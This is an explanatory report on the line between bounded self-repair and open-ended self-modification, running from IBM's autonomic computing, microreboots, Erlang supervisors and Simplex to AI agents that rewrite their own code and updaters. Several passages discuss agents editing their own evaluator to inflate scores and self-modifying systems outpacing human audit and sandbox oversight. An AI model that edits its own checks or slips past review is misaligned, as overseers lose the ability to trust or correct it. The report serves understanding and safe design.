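# Bounded self-repair and open-ended self-modification in AI systems

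## What separates a system that repairs itself from one that rewrites itself?

Computer systems can change themselves while they run, but some may change far more than others. A simple repair is a server restarting a program that has crashed. From 2001 on, engineers in autonomic computing built larger self-repairing systems, in which a supervising program monitors a component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, under instructions from people. AI agents are programs built around a language model that pursue a task by calling software tools and reading the results. Some agents now make much larger changes by editing their own instructions and source code, and some systems retrain the model itself.

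Self-repair returns a system to a working state that was specified before anything broke, using actions its designers had already provided. In *Dalek* (2026), a design for software agents that construct and restore their own parts, "self-maintenance" means removing a deviation from a target that existed before the repair began.

Self-modification is a system's lasting change to its own settings, prompts, memory, code or weights (the learned numbers inside a model that determine its outputs). A chatbot may answer differently once a user mentions being a doctor, but this is not self-modification if the difference vanishes with the conversation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes such temporary state from the agent's configuration. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) requires that a later run load the accepted change.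 Under its definition, an agent that adds lines to a log or shortens a long conversation under fixed rules has not revised itself, but an agent that learns a reusable procedure may have.

Self-repair and self-modification overlap. A server that restarts a crashed program repairs itself without modifying itself. It does both if it follows a rule its designers wrote and permanently doubles a waiting time to bring its failure rate back under a set limit.

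Open-ended self-modification has no fixed list of permitted changes and no end state, and it may extend to the procedure that makes the changes. Much of the literature calls this "recursive self-improvement", a term that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007. Yudkowsky meant a gain in the capacity to improve, rather than a gain at some task. However, a system can rewrite itself freely and get worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adopts a distinction between "structural" recursion, in which an inherited revision controls a later round of changes, and "effective" recursion, which must also yield better successors on a comparable budget and under independent assessment.

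### A scale with tuning in the middle

Parameter tuning falls between repair and rewriting. In tuning, a system picks new values for settings that people have exposed to it, such as the size of a cache or the length of a wait. This goes beyond restoring a known state because the system can arrive at a value nobody had thought of, but it cannot add a setting. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a work on the general theory of agency, makes a similar distinction between a merely adaptive agent, which updates parameters "within an already established repertoire", and an open-ended one, which can alter the variables and constraints themselves.

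For AI agents, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) marks off four levels. At level 0 the agent follows a workflow set before the task starts. At level 1 it adapts within a single task. At level 2 it carries revisions of its model or surrounding software from one stage to the next, but the program that makes those revisions, the updater, stays the same. At level 3 the updater changes too. Write A for the agent, E for its accumulated experience, U for the updater and k for the stage:

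- Level 2: Aₖ₊₁ = U₀(Aₖ, E)
- Level 3: Uₖ = Γ(Uₖ₋₁, E), where Γ is whatever revises the updater

The subscript on U marks the distinction. U₀ is the same program at every stage, however much the agent changes. By this measure, several methods called recursive self-improvement belong at level 2. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the same test as whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about.

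A system at a higher level is not necessarily better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes building an effective improver from making its rules editable, and a good updater that never changes may well outperform a poor one that can rewrite itself.

### The parts of an agent that can change

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffolding, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent; many papers call it the harness. Scaffolding divides in turn into prompts, memory, tools and control code. For an agent that looks after a server, changes to each part might look like this:

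| Part | What it does | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Add "check the database before restarting the server" |
| Memory | Keeps records between tasks | Store a note that backups slow the database on Mondays |
| Tools | Let the model act, by running programs | Write a script that measures response times |
| Control code | Decides when to call the model, what to run and when to stop | Retry a failed step three times instead of once |
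| Weights | Determine what the model produces from a given input | Train the model further on logs of past incidents |

Wei and colleagues divide the scaffolding by the role each item plays. The model interprets instructions and stored experience, and may misread or ignore them, whereas tools and control logic run as code. Editing the code that enforces a spending limit is therefore a different kind of change from editing an instruction to spend sparingly.

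The evaluator, which consists of the code, data and records that score a proposed change, matters as much as any component in the table. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes self-improvement depend on the evaluator by definition, because "better" has no meaning without the standard it supplies. In the scheme of Wei and colleagues, an agent may revise its internal critics and provisional checks but not the final assessment. Such a restriction prevents a system from editing its score to raise it without changing anything else.

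### Five questions and one timeout

Labels such as "self-evolving" leave most of this unsaid, so researchers have begun to describe systems by their design choices. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists nine of these, among them what changes, what makes the change, where the feedback comes from and what counts as acceptable. To place a system on the scale from repair to rewriting, five questions are enough:

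1. Which parts can it edit?
2. Which changes are available to it?
3. Who sets the target?
4. What must a change pass before adoption?
5. Can it be reversed?

Reversal has no entry of its own among the nine choices, though it decides how much a mistake costs.

Suppose a web server requests records from a database and gives up on any request after 30 seconds. The database slows down, and requests start to fail. The server and the program that manages it count as one system here, and that program could be any of three kinds. An autonomic manager, which monitors and adjusts another component under policies set by people, raises the timeout to 60 seconds, as a rule allows it to do when more than 2 per cent of requests fail. A code-editing agent rewrites the function that decides timeouts, so that the wait now depends on the size of the query and the recent load. A procedure-editing agent rewrites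 the way it makes such edits, so that from now on it reads the database logs first and drafts ten candidate functions instead of one.

The systems differ in what they can edit. The manager can change a single number but not the rule that governs it. The code-editing agent can change a piece of control code but not its own method of working. The procedure-editing agent can change its method of working as well.

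The available changes differ even more. The manager can make only one change, from 30 to 60 seconds. If its rule allowed any whole number of seconds in that range, it would have 31 values to choose from, which is ordinary tuning. With ten such settings, there would be 31¹⁰ combinations, or about 820 trillion. Nobody could test them all, but anyone could say in advance that no wait would exceed a minute. A newly written function offers no such guarantee. It might return 45 seconds or 45,000, or it might also delete a log file. The number of possible changes is therefore a poor guide to where a system falls between self-repair and open-ended self-modification. It matters more whether people can say something beforehand that is true of every possible change.

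*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) bases a related diagnostic on whether the set of code changes an agent can reach stays fixed or keeps expanding. The paper's mathematical model predicts diminishing returns if the set stays fixed, but the gains might continue if it keeps expanding. The set can expand even when the model's weights don't change, because new tools and code can extend what the same model can do. For example, the procedure-editing agent may later draft functions that it could not draft today.

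People can set the target for all three programs, and in the *Dalek* experiments the tasks, specifications and diagnoses also came from outside the machine. But a target that is harmless for a system that can take few actions can be dangerous for one that can take many. For example, a ten-hour timeout would almost perfectly meet the target "fewer timeout errors" but leave users looking at a blank page. The manager cannot set one, since its rule caps timeouts at 60 seconds. The code-editing agent can, unless someone has written the target more carefully. The procedure-editing agent may also change which measurements it consults when it drafts an edit, and so pursue something slightly different while the official target stays the same.

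The manager's change takes effect without a new test because people already reviewed the rule, and that review covers every later use of it. New code needs an admission test, a check that a proposed change must pass before the system adopts it. Here, that might mean running the new function against a recording of last week's traffic. *CARE* (2026), a customer-service agent built for production use, diagnoses its errors and retrains its model automatically, but a new version reaches customers only through evaluation and deployment gates. Ren and colleagues add that the agent proposing changes should not also accept them, because it then falls into a self-confirming loop.

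A new editing procedure is harder to test than a new function because its value depends on the edits it will produce, most of which do not exist yet. Ten good trial edits are some evidence that the eleventh will be good, but the eleventh may address a fault unlike any in the trials.

To reverse its change, the manager replaces 60 with 30. The code-editing agent's operators can restore the earlier version of the file if they kept one. But if the procedure-editing agent makes twelve edits with its new procedure before anyone notices a fault, restoring the old procedure leaves all twelve in place, and someone must find and judge each of them. Changes to weights raise a different difficulty. Ren and colleagues write that a bad prompt is easy to revert, but a regression that training has absorbed into the model is notoriously hard to trace.

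The five answers can vary independently. An agent may be able to edit all of its own code but still need a person to approve every change, while a program that tunes one number may do so unchecked, on equipment where a wrong value causes permanent damage. Describing a system's place on the scale therefore requires all five answers, and these can differ considerably between two systems with the same label.

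### Where present systems stand

In a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. They describe this work as "bounded loops with human-specified objectives". Usually, an automatic signal guides the changes, while people audit the outcome and control deployment. Of the 45 systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69 per cent work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. In robotics, too, few systems change the improvement process itself, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026).

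These counts cover published research. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see work inside the leading AI companies only through what the companies release, so the record is probably least complete for the most advanced systems.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe agents that can rewrite the procedure that generates their own modifications. The researchers do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and they ran their experiments in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what running code can reach), with logging and human oversight. But they expect that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable, because the systems could change faster than people can audit or interpret them.

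This forecast is compatible with the surveys, which describe present systems. In another of the surveys, Ren and colleagues do not assume that the present bounds will hold. They consider the risks most severe where an agent can modify its own source code or operating logic, and they advise treating any self-improving agent as untrusted code and running it in a protected environment.

Researchers disagree, however, over what "open-ended" should mean. Chen and colleagues reserve the word for systems that alter the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external anchor. Zhang and colleagues apply it to agents that rewrite the machinery while the evaluator, task data and underlying model stay fixed, so their system fits neither half of the survey's division cleanly. This report defines open-ended modification as having no fixed list of changes and no end state, which covers their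 system. Zhang and colleagues also observe that every practical system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware. For future work, they suggest letting agents modify more of what now lies beyond that boundary, beginning with the outer search process and the evaluation protocols.

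## What did autonomic computing let a system change about itself?

IBM launched autonomic computing in October 2001 with *Autonomic Computing*, a manifesto by its head of research, Paul Horn. Horn called complexity the computer industry's largest obstacle. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, and a single server could have hundreds of possible configurations that administrators had to sort out by hand. Horn expected demand for skilled staff to more than double within six years, but he thought hiring more people would not be enough, because systems had begun to need decisions faster than anyone could make them. He proposed that computers should manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system manages heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. He admitted that this was paradoxical, because making systems simpler to run meant building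 more complex ones.

IBM researchers Kephart and Chess turned the idea into a research programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They wanted systems that would configure, tune, heal and protect themselves under objectives set by administrators. Only healing is self-repair in the strict sense, so the programme went beyond repair from the start. A system that installs an upgrade, for example, replaces its own code.

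### Manager and managed element

The design pairs an autonomic manager with a managed element, an ordinary resource such as a database, a printer or a server. Sensors send measurements to the manager, and effectors carry out the manager's changes. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) lists response time and memory use as possible measurements for a web server. An effector might change one configuration setting or add a server to a cluster.

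The manager runs a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and all four steps use a shared store of knowledge. In an example from IBM lecture slides (2004), the manager is monitoring an application server when it detects an event meaning that the server is missing a dependency. It analyzes the event by matching it to a stored symptom, whose listed cause is a wrongly configured path (the location where the server looks for a file). The plan is the action stored for that symptom, which is to configure the path. The manager executes this plan through an effector and resumes monitoring.

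The manager discovers nothing new here. IBM noted that before the manager could operate, someone had to describe the symptoms and their treatable causes, list the sensors and effectors, write the policies and load all of this in.

More elaborate managers keep a model of the whole system and test each planned change on it. If the change would break a constraint, the manager can reject it before changing the real system. This only works while the model is up to date. Huebscher and McCann point out that an overloaded server may recover while the manager is still planning, in which case the manager applies a fix for a problem that no longer exists.

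The division into two parts also limits what the manager can change. It can't change a setting that has no effector, and it can't change its own program, though another manager with effectors on that program could. IBM (2004) taught a scheme that stacked managers in this way. An "orchestrating" manager translates business policy into goals and passes them to the managers below, which operate the effectors. A manager could therefore take its immediate goals from another program, although people had written the policy at the top.

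### Three kinds of policy

White, Hanson and colleagues, in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004), distinguish action policies, goal policies and utility functions. A made-up case makes the differences easier to see. An online shop can run on one to four servers, and each server costs $10 an hour. The owner estimates that the shop would earn $120 an hour if pages appeared instantly, and that each second of waiting loses $20 of this. With r for the response time in seconds and n for the number of servers, the hourly profit is:

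U = 120 − 20r − 10n

| Servers | Response time, ordinary day | U | Response time, busy day | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 s | 46 | 6.0 s | −10 |
| 2 | 1.8 s | 64 | 4.2 s | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 s | 66 | 3.8 s | 14 |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 60 | 3.6 s | 8 |

Extra servers help little on the busy day because the database behind them is the bottleneck.

An action policy names a condition and a step, for example "if the response time exceeds 2 seconds, add a server". On the ordinary day the manager starts with one server, measures 3.2 seconds, adds a second server and stops at 1.8. On the busy day it adds servers until it has all four, although the last one costs $10 and saves only $4 worth of waiting. Action policies are easy to write, but they can conflict. Huebscher and McCann describe two parts of a system whose rules both call for more resources when there are too few for both. Some conflicts appear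 only while the system is running, and a person may have to settle them.

A goal policy specifies the result, such as "the response time must not exceed 2 seconds", and leaves the steps to the manager. The manager now needs a model that predicts the response time for each number of servers. On the ordinary day, two, three and four servers all meet the goal, and the policy gives no basis for choosing among them. On the busy day, none of them does, and the manager cannot determine which failure is the least bad.

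A utility function gives every state a number, and the manager looks for the state with the highest number. Here it would run three servers on the ordinary day and two on the busy day. The owner may well object to losing a server when the shop is full, but the mistake is the owner's, because the formula gives a second of waiting the same weight however many customers are waiting. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) allows utility to depend on demand as well as on the level of service, which would let the owner correct the mistake.

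The manager's discretion grows from one kind of policy to the next. Under the action policy, the owner chose the step. The goal policy left the step to the manager but still fixed the target. Under the utility function, the manager in effect chose the target too, settling for 1.2 seconds on one day and 4.2 on the other. The range of actions available to it stayed the same throughout, because it had one effector and could never run fewer than one server or more than four. The owner could predict the manager's next step from the action policy alone, but predicting its choice under the utility function would also require its forecasts of response times.

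### An upgrade that fails

Kephart and Chess illustrate self-healing with an accounting system that upgrades itself. The system checks for new versions of its components, judges whether the advertised features are worthwhile, and installs an upgrade of five modules. Regression tests then check that the software still gives correct results. Within minutes they find faulty output in three of the new modules, and the system immediately reverts to the old version.

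When three modules produce wrong output, only one of them may be defective, since a module that receives a wrong figure will usually pass on another. A diagnostic program obtains a map of which modules depend on which and combines it with the log files to infer which module is defective. It reports its findings to a software developer, who corrects the module for inclusion in a later upgrade.

In this example, the system decided for itself to upgrade and then to go back, and it identified a suspected cause of the problem, but it wrote no code. People had written both versions of every module, and a person wrote the correction. Replacing five modules may be a much larger change than editing one line, but the system was only switching between versions it had been given.

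Kephart and Chess describe repair in general the same way. The system matches its diagnosis against known patches, installs the right one and tests again. If no patch fits, it alerts a programmer. Two years later, in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart (2005) still thought that carrying out the remedy was perhaps the hardest stage to automate. One approach he described was for the manager to look up each diagnosis in a large database of known symptoms and their remedies. Another was to restart the faulty component without finding out what had gone wrong. Neither gives the system a remedy that its designers had not already thought of. A new kind of fault goes to a person, unless a restart or a replacement part happens to clear it.

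### Unity, a working prototype

IBM's researchers tried out these ideas in Unity, a small self-managing data centre. Chess, Segal and colleagues describe its parts, all separate programs, in *Unity* (2004). Each application has its own manager, and a resource arbiter divides the servers among the applications. Administrators enter policies into a repository. A registry lets the programs find one another, and a sentinel checks whether they still respond.

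To divide the servers, the arbiter queries each application manager for the value of having no servers, one server, two servers and so on. The manager calculates these values from a utility function and a model of its own performance. The arbiter then picks the division with the highest total value, without needing information about what the applications do.

*A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) describes a 575-second run of Unity with two applications and three servers. The first application simulated an electronic trading platform. Its utility was close to 1,000 when responses were fast and dropped steeply to zero at response times around 30 milliseconds. The second was a long batch job, with a utility of 0 with no servers, 200 with one, 300 with two and 350 with three.

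While trading was quiet, one server earned nearly the full 1,000 from trading, and the other two earned 300 from the batch job. Moving a second server to trading would have added almost nothing there and reduced the batch job's earnings by 100. When demand rose and trading needed two servers to respond quickly, the arbiter moved one over from the batch job, and the total was about 1,200.

Demand then rose so far that even three servers could not bring trading's response time low enough to have any value. The arbiter gave all three to the batch job, which was worth 350. This correctly maximised the function the arbiter had been given, but it left the trading customers with no server at the busiest moment of the run. Later in the run, the researchers replaced the trading curve with a gentler one centred on 40 milliseconds. At the next peak, the application manager calculated that three servers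 would give trading some value.

Unity could therefore change which application each server worked for, but not the utility functions, which people entered through the policy repository. In these experiments the researchers also held the servers' settings constant and gave the trading manager a performance model measured in advance. Walsh and colleagues report sampling each point of that model for 15 minutes. Their design allows for a learning component that would revise the model from experience, and they expected larger data centres to need one.

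Self-healing was narrower still, because Unity could repair only one kind of part, the policy repository. It kept several synchronised copies of the repository on different machines. If the sentinel found that a copy had stopped responding, it notified the arbiter. The arbiter gave that copy's duties to a surviving copy and started a replacement on another machine, which then fetched the current policies from the other copies. The arbiter never placed two copies on the same machine or reused a machine on which a copy had failed. Chess and colleagues had hard-coded both rules. Their method did not withstand a split in the network, and it did not yet protect the registry or the arbiter, on which the repair depended.

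The same procedure could also change the software. If administrators made a new version available and shut down the old copies one at a time, Unity would replace each with a copy of the new version without interrupting the service. The quality of the replacement depended on what people had supplied.

Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, recounts how IBM brought Unity's approach from the laboratory into two commercial products, though only gradually because the products' release schedules did not match.

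### What the founders worried about

Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to reduce human error but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people made in setting goals. Such mistakes would also be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system only indirectly. They wanted systems to check new goals for contradictions and dangers, and to fall back on some built-in notion of acceptable behaviour if those checks failed, but they did not say how to build such a notion.

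Kephart later gave a good example of how easily a sensible goal goes wrong. An administrator wants to save energy on cooling but keep all ten temperature sensors in a data centre below a maximum. A natural formula gives each sensor a 1 if it is below the maximum and a 0 if it is not, then multiplies the ten numbers. The result is 0 if one sensor is too hot, and also 0 if all ten are. Most administrators would much rather have one hot spot than ten, but a manager using this formula has no reason to prefer it. Kephart's remedy was to replace the sudden drop from 1 to 0 with a smooth curve:

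score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(Tmax − T)))

A sensor one degree too hot now scores about 0.12. If the other nine are comfortably cool, the product is also about 0.12, but if all ten are one degree too hot, it is less than one in a billion. The formula now ranks the two cases correctly, but someone first had to notice the problem by thinking of a case in which the original formula gave an absurd answer.

Security was another worry, because an attacker who can alter a high-level policy doesn't need to break into each machine. The managers will carry out the new policy themselves. Kephart and Chess foresaw "fraudulent persuasion" of autonomic elements (their term for a manager together with what it manages). White and colleagues responded with restrictions on access. For example, one administrative program might have authority to send an element only monitoring policies, while another could replace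 any policy. Elements could communicate only through their declared interfaces, and especially sensitive operations might need the agreement of several elements. These measures mostly check who is giving an instruction, so they do little against a bad policy from someone entitled to send it.

The founders also feared that managers would destabilize one another. Suppose one manager saves power by switching off a server whenever the average load falls below 50 per cent, and another starts a server whenever responses take longer than 2 seconds. Three servers are running at 45 per cent load. The first manager switches one off, which raises the load on the other two to 67.5 per cent and slows responses to 2.3 seconds. The second manager starts the server again, the load falls back to 45 per cent, and the cycle repeats, even though both managers are following their policies and either would be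 harmless alone.

Learning makes this harder to rule out. As Kephart explained in 2005, the usual proofs that a learning program will converge apply only in a stable environment. When several programs learn at once, each keeps changing the others' environment, and they may never converge. Reviewing each manager separately would not reveal the problem.

Kephart and Chess also predicted that the boundary between manager and managed element might one day "melt away", leaving elements with few constraints on their internal structure. They mentioned this without alarm, as a likely result of better engineering. It would matter a good deal for safety, because the boundary lets people list the effectors and say in advance what the manager can change. White and colleagues already left the inside of each element to its designers and regulated only its outward behaviour. Such rules can prevent one element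 from tampering with another, but they don't restrict what an element does to itself.

### Did IBM intend the limits to last?

Many of the limits look temporary in the founders' writings. Horn expected systems to heal themselves by following rules written by human experts at first, and to "discover new rules on their own" as they became more intelligent. Kephart and Chess imagined that systems would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and finally take lower-level decisions themselves as people came to trust them. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, by Ganek and Corbi, set out a framework for moving gradually to self-management. Unity's builders regarded their fixed precautions as provisional, and hoped that a later version would work out for itself, from a general aim such as reliability, that copies belong on different machines.

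The limits on learning also had practical causes. Kephart observed that a learning program usually improves by trial and error, while customers expect a system to perform well from the first day. A database could also have several hundred adjustable settings, and he thought a program could learn fast enough only if someone cut these to one or two dozen. These are objections to slow learning and to bad service while the system learns, rather than arguments that a system shouldn't find its own remedies.

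Kephart welcomed an experiment by Littman and colleagues in which a program learned to repair a network without diagnosing it. The researchers injected many kinds of fault during training, and the program learned which tests and repairs brought the highest reward. Kephart asked whether the method would work on larger systems. The program had more freedom than a symptom database allows, but it could only choose among the repairs available to it and could not write new ones.

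Human control over goals is more plausibly a principle. Kephart and Chess included it in their definition of autonomic computing, and they still had people set the goals when they described systems far more capable than any they could build. They allowed elements to receive policies from other elements, so a person would not necessarily approve each instruction, but the authority was ultimately supposed to come from people.

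Horn's manifesto for IBM listed "adaptive algorithms" among the unsolved problems. These were sets of rules that would use past experience to improve the rules. An autonomic manager built this way could go well beyond tuning, and if it could also revise its rules for making improvements, it would be changing its own method of change. Horn saw this as a technical challenge, and the only limit he proposed was that any rules the system discovered should serve the goals its user had specified.

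## How was automatic repair kept from doing harm, and when did it fail?

A repair program with only a few permitted actions can still do damage. It may restart the wrong component, restart the right one thousands of times, or install a fix that breaks something else. Some engineers made each repair cause so little disruption that a mistaken one hardly mattered, and others capped the number of attempts. For aircraft and factories, where a mistake may be irreversible, engineers kept a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one. A later research system wrote its own patches and discarded those that performed badly.

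### Restarting one small part

Restarting cures many software failures even when nobody knows the cause, but it erases whatever the program held in memory. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, reduced this loss by restarting a single component of an application while the rest kept running.

The technique works only if designers have built the application for it. Components must be small and isolated from one another. Data that must survive a restart, such as a customer's bids, must be kept in a separate store. If a component calls another that is restarting, it must be able to wait and try again. Components should also hold resources such as memory on a lease, so that anything a restarted component fails to release is freed when the lease expires.

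The researchers built an auction site along these lines and ran it with 500 simulated customers. A separate program, the recovery manager, received reports of failed pages. It had a map of the components behind each page, and for each failure, it added a point to the score of every component involved. When the scores crossed thresholds the researchers had set by hand, the manager restarted the suspect component. If the failures continued, it restarted progressively larger parts of the system, up to the operating system. If that didn't help, or if the same failures kept coming back, it notified a human administrator.

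| What restarts | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| A group of five linked components | 0.83 seconds |
| The component that produces web pages | 1.03 seconds |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process that runs the application | 19.1 seconds |

The researchers then injected three faults, ten minutes apart. When the manager restarted the whole server process each time, 11,752 requests failed, or 3,917 per fault. With microreboots, 233 failed, or 78 per fault. The researchers estimated that a cluster of 24 servers could undergo about 23 process restarts a year, or 683 microreboots, and still answer 99.9999 per cent of its requests.

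Mistaken restarts are also easier to accept when each one causes few failed requests. If the manager restarts healthy components 49 times before it restarts the faulty one, 98 per cent of its restarts are mistaken. Yet the 50 microreboots together cause 50 × 78 = 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than a single, correctly timed process restart.

This argument does not hold when the fault has reached the stored data. The researchers planted some values that were plausible but wrong, for example by swapping two users' ID numbers. A restart got the site running again, but people then had to repair the database by hand, as they would have after restarting the whole process. Some of these faults were also hard to notice. To catch an altered dollar amount in a bid, the researchers needed a detector that compared each page with the same page from a second, healthy copy of the site.

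The separate store therefore protects corrupted data from the restart as well as good data. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that the more an application keeps outside its components, the less a restart can clean up. They constructed a case in which a component locked part of a database over a connection that the server had no record of, and shared that connection with another component. Restarting the first component left the lock in place until the session timed out, whereas a full restart would have released it at once.

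One part of the system learned which components to restart first. When free memory fell below 35 per cent, it restarted components one after another until 80 per cent was free. It recorded how much memory each restart released, and next time it began with the components that had released the most. In a 30-minute test 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the researchers restarted the whole process. The learning affected only the order of the restarts, so a mistake in what it learned could cause little more than a few unnecessary half-second interruptions.

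### Knowing when to stop

A restart is useless if the program immediately crashes again for the same reason. Recovery can itself fail, as *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) points out, so a system needs a plan for trying again. In Erlang, a programming language first developed for telephone exchanges, programs called supervisors start other processes, monitor them and restart those that terminate. The *Supervisor Behaviour* chapter of Erlang's documentation describes how to limit these restarts with two numbers, N and T. If more than N restarts occur within T seconds, the supervisor terminates all of its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts it or terminates too. By default, N is 1 and T is 5.

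Suppose a programmer allows at most five restarts in 30 seconds, and a payment process crashes two seconds after every start. The supervisor restarts it at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. The crash at 12 seconds would require a sixth restart, so the supervisor shuts everything down and passes the problem to the level above. A restart from that level also replaces the neighbouring processes, which may help if one of them was causing the crashes. But it also loses any processes that someone added while the program was running.

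If the process instead crashes every seven seconds, no 30-second period contains more than five restarts, so the supervisor never exceeds its limit and restarts the process more than 12,000 times a day. Erlang's documentation therefore advises programmers to choose a restart rate they could accept indefinitely. Increasing T to an hour would stop this loop, but it would also make the supervisor stop restarting processes after six unrelated crashes within an hour.

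Restart limits multiply across levels of supervisors. If two supervisors, one above the other, each allow ten restarts, a crashing process below them restarts 100 times before the application stops. A third level would make it 1,000. Someone who reviewed each supervisor's modest settings separately could easily miss the total. The documentation suggests setting the top supervisor's limit lower, such as to three.

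A restart limit caps the number of attempts but doesn't restrict what each attempt does. If a payment process charges a customer's card just before it crashes each time, the original run and five restarts produce six charges. If the process charges the wrong amount without crashing, the supervisor doesn't react.

### Keeping a way back

Restarting a control program cannot undo a collision the machine has already had. For such cases, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex, a way to run unproven control software without having to trust it. Their immediate concern was upgrades, because factories and armed forces were keeping outdated software for fear that a faulty new version could stop a plant or worse. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow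 the majority, but this made upgrades harder. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the others outvoted them, however good the new version was. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed.

Simplex pairs a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller keeps control only while the simple one could still take over and keep the machine safe. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes the version in Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

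*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) states the conditions mathematically. The machine's state, x, is a list of numbers such as its position and speed.

- Ω is the set of acceptable states.
- R, the recoverable region, is a part of Ω. If the machine is in R when the simple controller takes over, that controller keeps it in R from then on.
- The switching rule hands control to the simple controller when x reaches the boundary of R and is about to leave.

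*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) applies the idea to individual commands. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command, even if its correctness is uncertain.

For example, a truck is driving towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, the truck needs v²/10 metres to stop, so R contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, that distance is 40 metres. The complex controller then outputs a command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for half a second. The truck would cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second, from which it would need 46.2 metres to stop.

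If the truck starts 60 metres from the wall, it will have 49.6 metres left after the command, so the monitor allows the command. If it starts 45 metres away, it will have only 34.6 metres left, so the monitor rejects the command, and the simple controller brakes and stops the truck with 5 metres to spare. In both cases, the monitor needs only the distance, the speed and the formula, and doesn't have to check whether accelerating was a good idea.

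Simplex therefore lets the complex controller issue any command that leaves the system in a recoverable state, rather than limiting it to a short list of permitted actions. Sha illustrates this with two sorting programs, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is verified. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A quick check then tests whether they are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The final answer is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that even a person could do it.

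Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software was complex and new. The plane's secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle. In the 1995 demonstration, a computer balanced a pendulum upright while audience members rewrote its control software and added any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience could improve the control but not degrade it.

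This guarantee requires that the complex software be unable to alter the simple controller or the switch. In the 1995 design, the complex parts could communicate with the outside only through the trusted safety unit. The simple controller must also act in time. If it takes control 0.3 seconds late, the truck travels another 6 metres at full speed and hits the wall. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) consider systems whose main controller may use AI and find that existing designs for backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

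The formula for R must also match the machine. Wang and colleagues warn that physical damage can change how a machine moves and so invalidate the region that engineers calculated beforehand. If worn brakes can slow the truck by only 2.5 metres per second squared, the truck that the monitor allowed to accelerate needs 92.5 metres to stop but has only 49.6, even though all the software worked as specified. RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model and hands over control early if the gap grows too large. Its backup controller can also handle damage, but only up to a limit that the engineers must know in advance.

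Two numbers describe a truck's state, and the formula for its recoverable region comes from physics. The recoverable region of an online shop or a company's network is much harder to define, and many such systems have no simple, verified substitute that could take over.

### Writing a patch and watching the result

Unlike microreboots and supervisors, which restart code that people have already written, ClearView produced new code. *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, which was designed to repair running Windows programs without their source code or human help. Its five steps can be illustrated with a hypothetical program that reads a number from each web page and uses it to pick an entry from a table.

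1. ClearView observes normal runs and learns conditions that held in all of them. Here, the number was always between 0 and 99.
2. Error detectors look for misbehaviour, such as the program writing outside the memory set aside for it.
3. When a detector raises an alarm, ClearView finds learned conditions that the failing run violated. An attacker's page has supplied the number −4.
4. It generates candidate patches that force the condition to hold. One patch might replace −4 with 0, and another might skip the step altogether.
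5. It keeps observing the patched program and selects the patch that does best.

A red team, a group playing the part of attackers, tested ClearView with ten exploits against a protected application. ClearView blocked every attack, at first by shutting the application down before the attack could take effect, as Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software* reported. For seven of the exploits, it then found a patch that let the application survive the attack and process later inputs correctly, on average about five minutes after the first exposure. The red team also tried to trick ClearView into adopting an undesirable patch, but ClearView discarded the patches that didn't work or did damage.

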